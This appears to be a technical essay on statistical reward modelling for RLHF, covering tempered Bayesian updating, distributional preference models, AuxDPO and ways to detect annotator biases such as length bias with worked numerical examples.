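Besides widening the posterior, tempering can improve predictions when ordinary Bayes fails to find the best model in its class. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) fitted curves to simulated data. About half the points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the rest were scattered randomly around a height of zero. The best curve was a flat line, but the model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. Given 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, ordinary Bayes favoured complicated curves and predicted badly. SafeBayes selected a tempering power of about 0.4 and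 predicted well.

Ordinary Bayesian updating failed because an average of many bad curves can predict the data better than the best single curve. The averaged prediction had little spread at the noiseless points and more elsewhere, which no single curve in the model allows. Bayes' rule favors this combined accuracy, so the posterior can keep its weight on curves that are each far from the best one.

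The prior gave the best model substantial probability, so the condition that fails is the one on the complexity of the class. In the supplementary material of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that a class with infinitely many possible predictors violates a condition in a convergence theorem by De Blasi and Walker. The condition requires that small regions with rapidly falling prior probabilities can cover the class. Violating it doesn't prove that the posterior fails to converge, but experiments provide evidence that it does. In these experiments, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50.

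The candid and soothing rewards show in miniature why a lower power helps. People choose A over B 60% of the time. Each vote for B multiplies the odds of the soothing reward by e ≈ 2.7, and each vote for A divides them by e. On average, a vote multiplies these odds by

0.6/e + 0.4 · e = 1.31

even though the candid reward fits better. If the candid reward were exactly right, the average would be 1, and a learner with even prior odds would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching odds of 100 to 1 for the soothing reward. Here the chance is 13%. With τ = 0.4, the average multiplier falls just below 1 and the chance is 0.8%. Grünwald and van Ommen's general argument is similar: with a low enough power, the tempered posterior equals an ordinary posterior under a different model, one that contains the truth.

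The danger probably grows with the number of rewards that can fit early votes by luck. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) includes a toy example in which ordinary Bayesian logistic regression fails, so the danger is not limited to curve fitting. But tempering only leads the learner to the model with the smallest KL divergence. That model contained the true curve in Grünwald and van Ommen's example, but in the earlier length example it is the reward that values useless words.

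### Richer models of choice

*Distributional preference learning* gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single score, so that the spread can represent hidden context. In one version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, as before. Another version spreads each response's probability over a list of evenly spaced reward values. Both then allow a cautious choice: the developer can rank responses by a low percentile of their distribution instead of the mean.

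Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier, ranking responses by the 1st percentile.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Listed values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
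| Listed values, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from caution, since the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked responses by mean reward. The models did detect the pooling. Responses explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the pooled data. In the version with listed values, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. These shares are informative only when compared within a version, because 0.53 came from pooled data in the first version and from harmlessness alone in the second.

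Choosing cautiously, by the 1st percentile of annotators' scores, can also favour the wrong response. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators preferred A by 1 and 40% preferred B by 10, so B has the higher average. If everyone scores A at 0, B gets −1 from the majority and 10 from the minority, and the 1st percentile favours A. If everyone instead scores B at 0, A gets 1 from the majority and −10 from the minority, and the 1st percentile favours B. The votes between A and B are the same in both cases, so the learner needs comparisons with other responses, or its prior, to decide which response is divisive. The extra parameters also leave fewer checks on the model. With all pairs of five responses compared, Bradley–Terry leaves six checks and the version with means and spreads leaves two.

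Modelling lapses creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose everyone scores A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0 but answers half the questions at random. The vote shares are the same as in the earlier pooled example, where half the annotators had these rewards and the other half had no preference. A learner that fits a lapse rate infers a gap of 2 between A and B, while one that fits two groups infers an average gap of 1. Both models fit perfectly, so the misfit J is zero, but the learners would disagree about whether to choose A over B if choosing A carried a penalty of 1.5.

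Knowing which annotator cast each vote would distinguish the two explanations in this case. With lapses, every annotator picks A over B 69% of the time, whereas with two groups, half of them do so 88% of the time and the rest 50%. Fitting a separate reward for each annotator removes the errors from pooling, but it leaves each person's own biases in place and has fewer votes to estimate each reward. Combining the rewards also requires a common unit. Suppose one annotator's log-odds favour A by 2 and another's favour B by 1.2. The average favours A by 0.4. But if the second annotator cares twice as much as those log-odds suggest and chooses more noisily, the average favours B by 0.2.

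Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness planned their moves. This could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network lost more accuracy than it gained. To separate biases from rewards, they needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people plan nearly optimally.

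### Extra variables for DPO

Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to correct a different error, DPO's limited reward class. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to each response's reward. These numbers must not change the policy that ordinary RLHF would choose, at least for small moves away from the original chatbot.

In their three-response example, the true rewards are (1, 2, 0) and DPO can represent only (a, −a, 0). The constraint lets AuxDPO add the same number u to the first two rewards, which gives (a + u, −a + u, 0). Comparing responses 1 and 2 gives 2a = −1, and comparing responses 1 and 3 gives a + u = 1. AuxDPO then finds a = −0.5 and u = 1.5, which reproduces the true rewards whatever the mix of these two comparisons. But if people compare only responses 1 and 3, that leaves one equation, a + u = 1, and a can take any value.

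Gopalan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The better of two other DPO variants reached 32.6%. When they trained on part of the benchmark, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

The theory may not explain these large gains. The practical version adds two variables per comparison, usually far fewer in total than the model's weights. If the responses affect the weights in linearly independent ways, enforcing the constraint exactly would set every extra variable to zero. The practical version only penalises violations, so its gains may come partly from how the penalty changes training. AuxDPO also assumes people's choices follow Bradley–Terry, so it doesn't correct for length bias or lapses.

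### Evidence with different errors

Even unlimited comparisons reveal only the sum of the true gap and the choice model's error. Another kind of evidence, such as ratings, gives an estimate equal to the true gap plus its own error. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the true gap and leaves the difference between the errors. If both estimates favor long answers by the same amount, that difference is zero and doesn't reveal the bias.

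The constructed table below gives the learner's remaining uncertainty about the gap after unlimited data from both sources. The priors for the gap and for the error in comparisons each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Additional evidence | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Same error as comparisons | 0.71 |
| Equally large error, correlation of 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Equally large error, independent | 0.58 |
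| Error with a standard deviation of 0.3, independent | 0.28 |

Different kinds of feedback are usually combined by multiplying their likelihoods, which treats their errors as independent. Suppose the prior and the errors in two kinds of feedback are normal with variance 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. A learner that treated the errors as independent would report a posterior standard deviation of 0.58 instead of 0.70, and would count their shared bias twice.

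**Ratings** can recover the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on people's true utilities converges to the average utility even with hidden context, which no method can guarantee from comparisons alone. In the 60/40 example, the regression would put B ahead by 3.4. But this requires everyone to use the same scale, and people may rate long answers too highly for the same reason they choose them. Annotators can also exaggerate their ratings to pull the average their way, just as people can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count of comparisons.

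**Stated reasons** can help distinguish a value from a bias. An annotator who chose a longer answer could say whether they would still prefer it after learning that its last paragraph repeats the first. Their reply is useful if reflection corrects the mistake, but people can also invent reasons for choices they made carelessly.

**Later outcomes**, such as whether a program runs or a user finishes a task, have errors of a different kind because they don't depend on how impressed an annotator was. But developers usually observe the outcome only for the response the user received, so they would need to assign responses at random to compare them fairly. Outcomes also cover only part of what people value.

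**Tests with known answers** measure a suspected bias directly. A developer could take pairs of equally good responses, add a hundred useless words to one response in each pair, and count how often people choose the longer one. A rate of 62% would mean a bias of about 0.5 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.5 for every extra hundred words would correct the earlier example, in which A was 200 words longer than B and had a fitted lead of 0.8 but was really worse by 0.2.

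With one vote on each of 100 padded pairs, this correction has a 95% margin of about ±0.8, which is too wide to determine the order. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about ±0.26. The developer must also assume that padding affects ordinary answers as much as test answers, and make the normative assumption that the extra words are useless.

A disagreement between two sources doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. For example, some people may prefer formatted lists because they find them pleasant to read, even if the lists don't help them finish a task faster. Treating task speed as the true measure of what these people want would then remove something they value along with any bias.

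### What a developer could publish

Developers could report how a reward model's conclusions change under other assumptions. According to Jewson, formal sensitivity analyses of the likelihood are rare, and parameters from different models are often hard to compare. Comparing the models' predictions instead isn't enough for rewards, because two learners can predict the same votes and disagree about which response is better. It would be more useful to compare the responses a chatbot would give under each version of the reward.

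The misfit J and the number of checks behind it would show how badly Bradley–Terry fits. Measuring J within a prompt requires at least three responses. The three-response example has three pairs, so at the earlier figure of about 180 votes per pair, detecting its misfit takes about 540 votes for one prompt. A developer could spread these votes over many prompts, but would then learn the average misfit rather than the misfit for any one prompt.

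The developer can get results under other query mixes without collecting new votes, by reweighting the existing votes and refitting the model, as long as those votes cover the comparisons in the new mix. For a large network, each mix requires another training run, although refitting only the last layer would give an approximation with less compute.

A developer could test sensitivity to the error prior by subtracting several plausible biases from the log-odds and refitting. In the example where A is 200 words longer, its fitted lead of 0.8 falls to 0.3 if each extra hundred words adds 0.25 to the log-odds, and disappears if each adds 0.4. Publishing this threshold would let readers apply their own beliefs about length bias and make it harder for the developer to report only the priors that support a preferred result.

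A limited budget should go first to tests with known answers, because J and reweighting can both look reassuring when a bias acts as a reward. A thousand padded pairs would add little to the cost of a dataset the size of Christian and colleagues', which had 77,000 comparisons. But each set of tests covers only one bias, which someone must already suspect.
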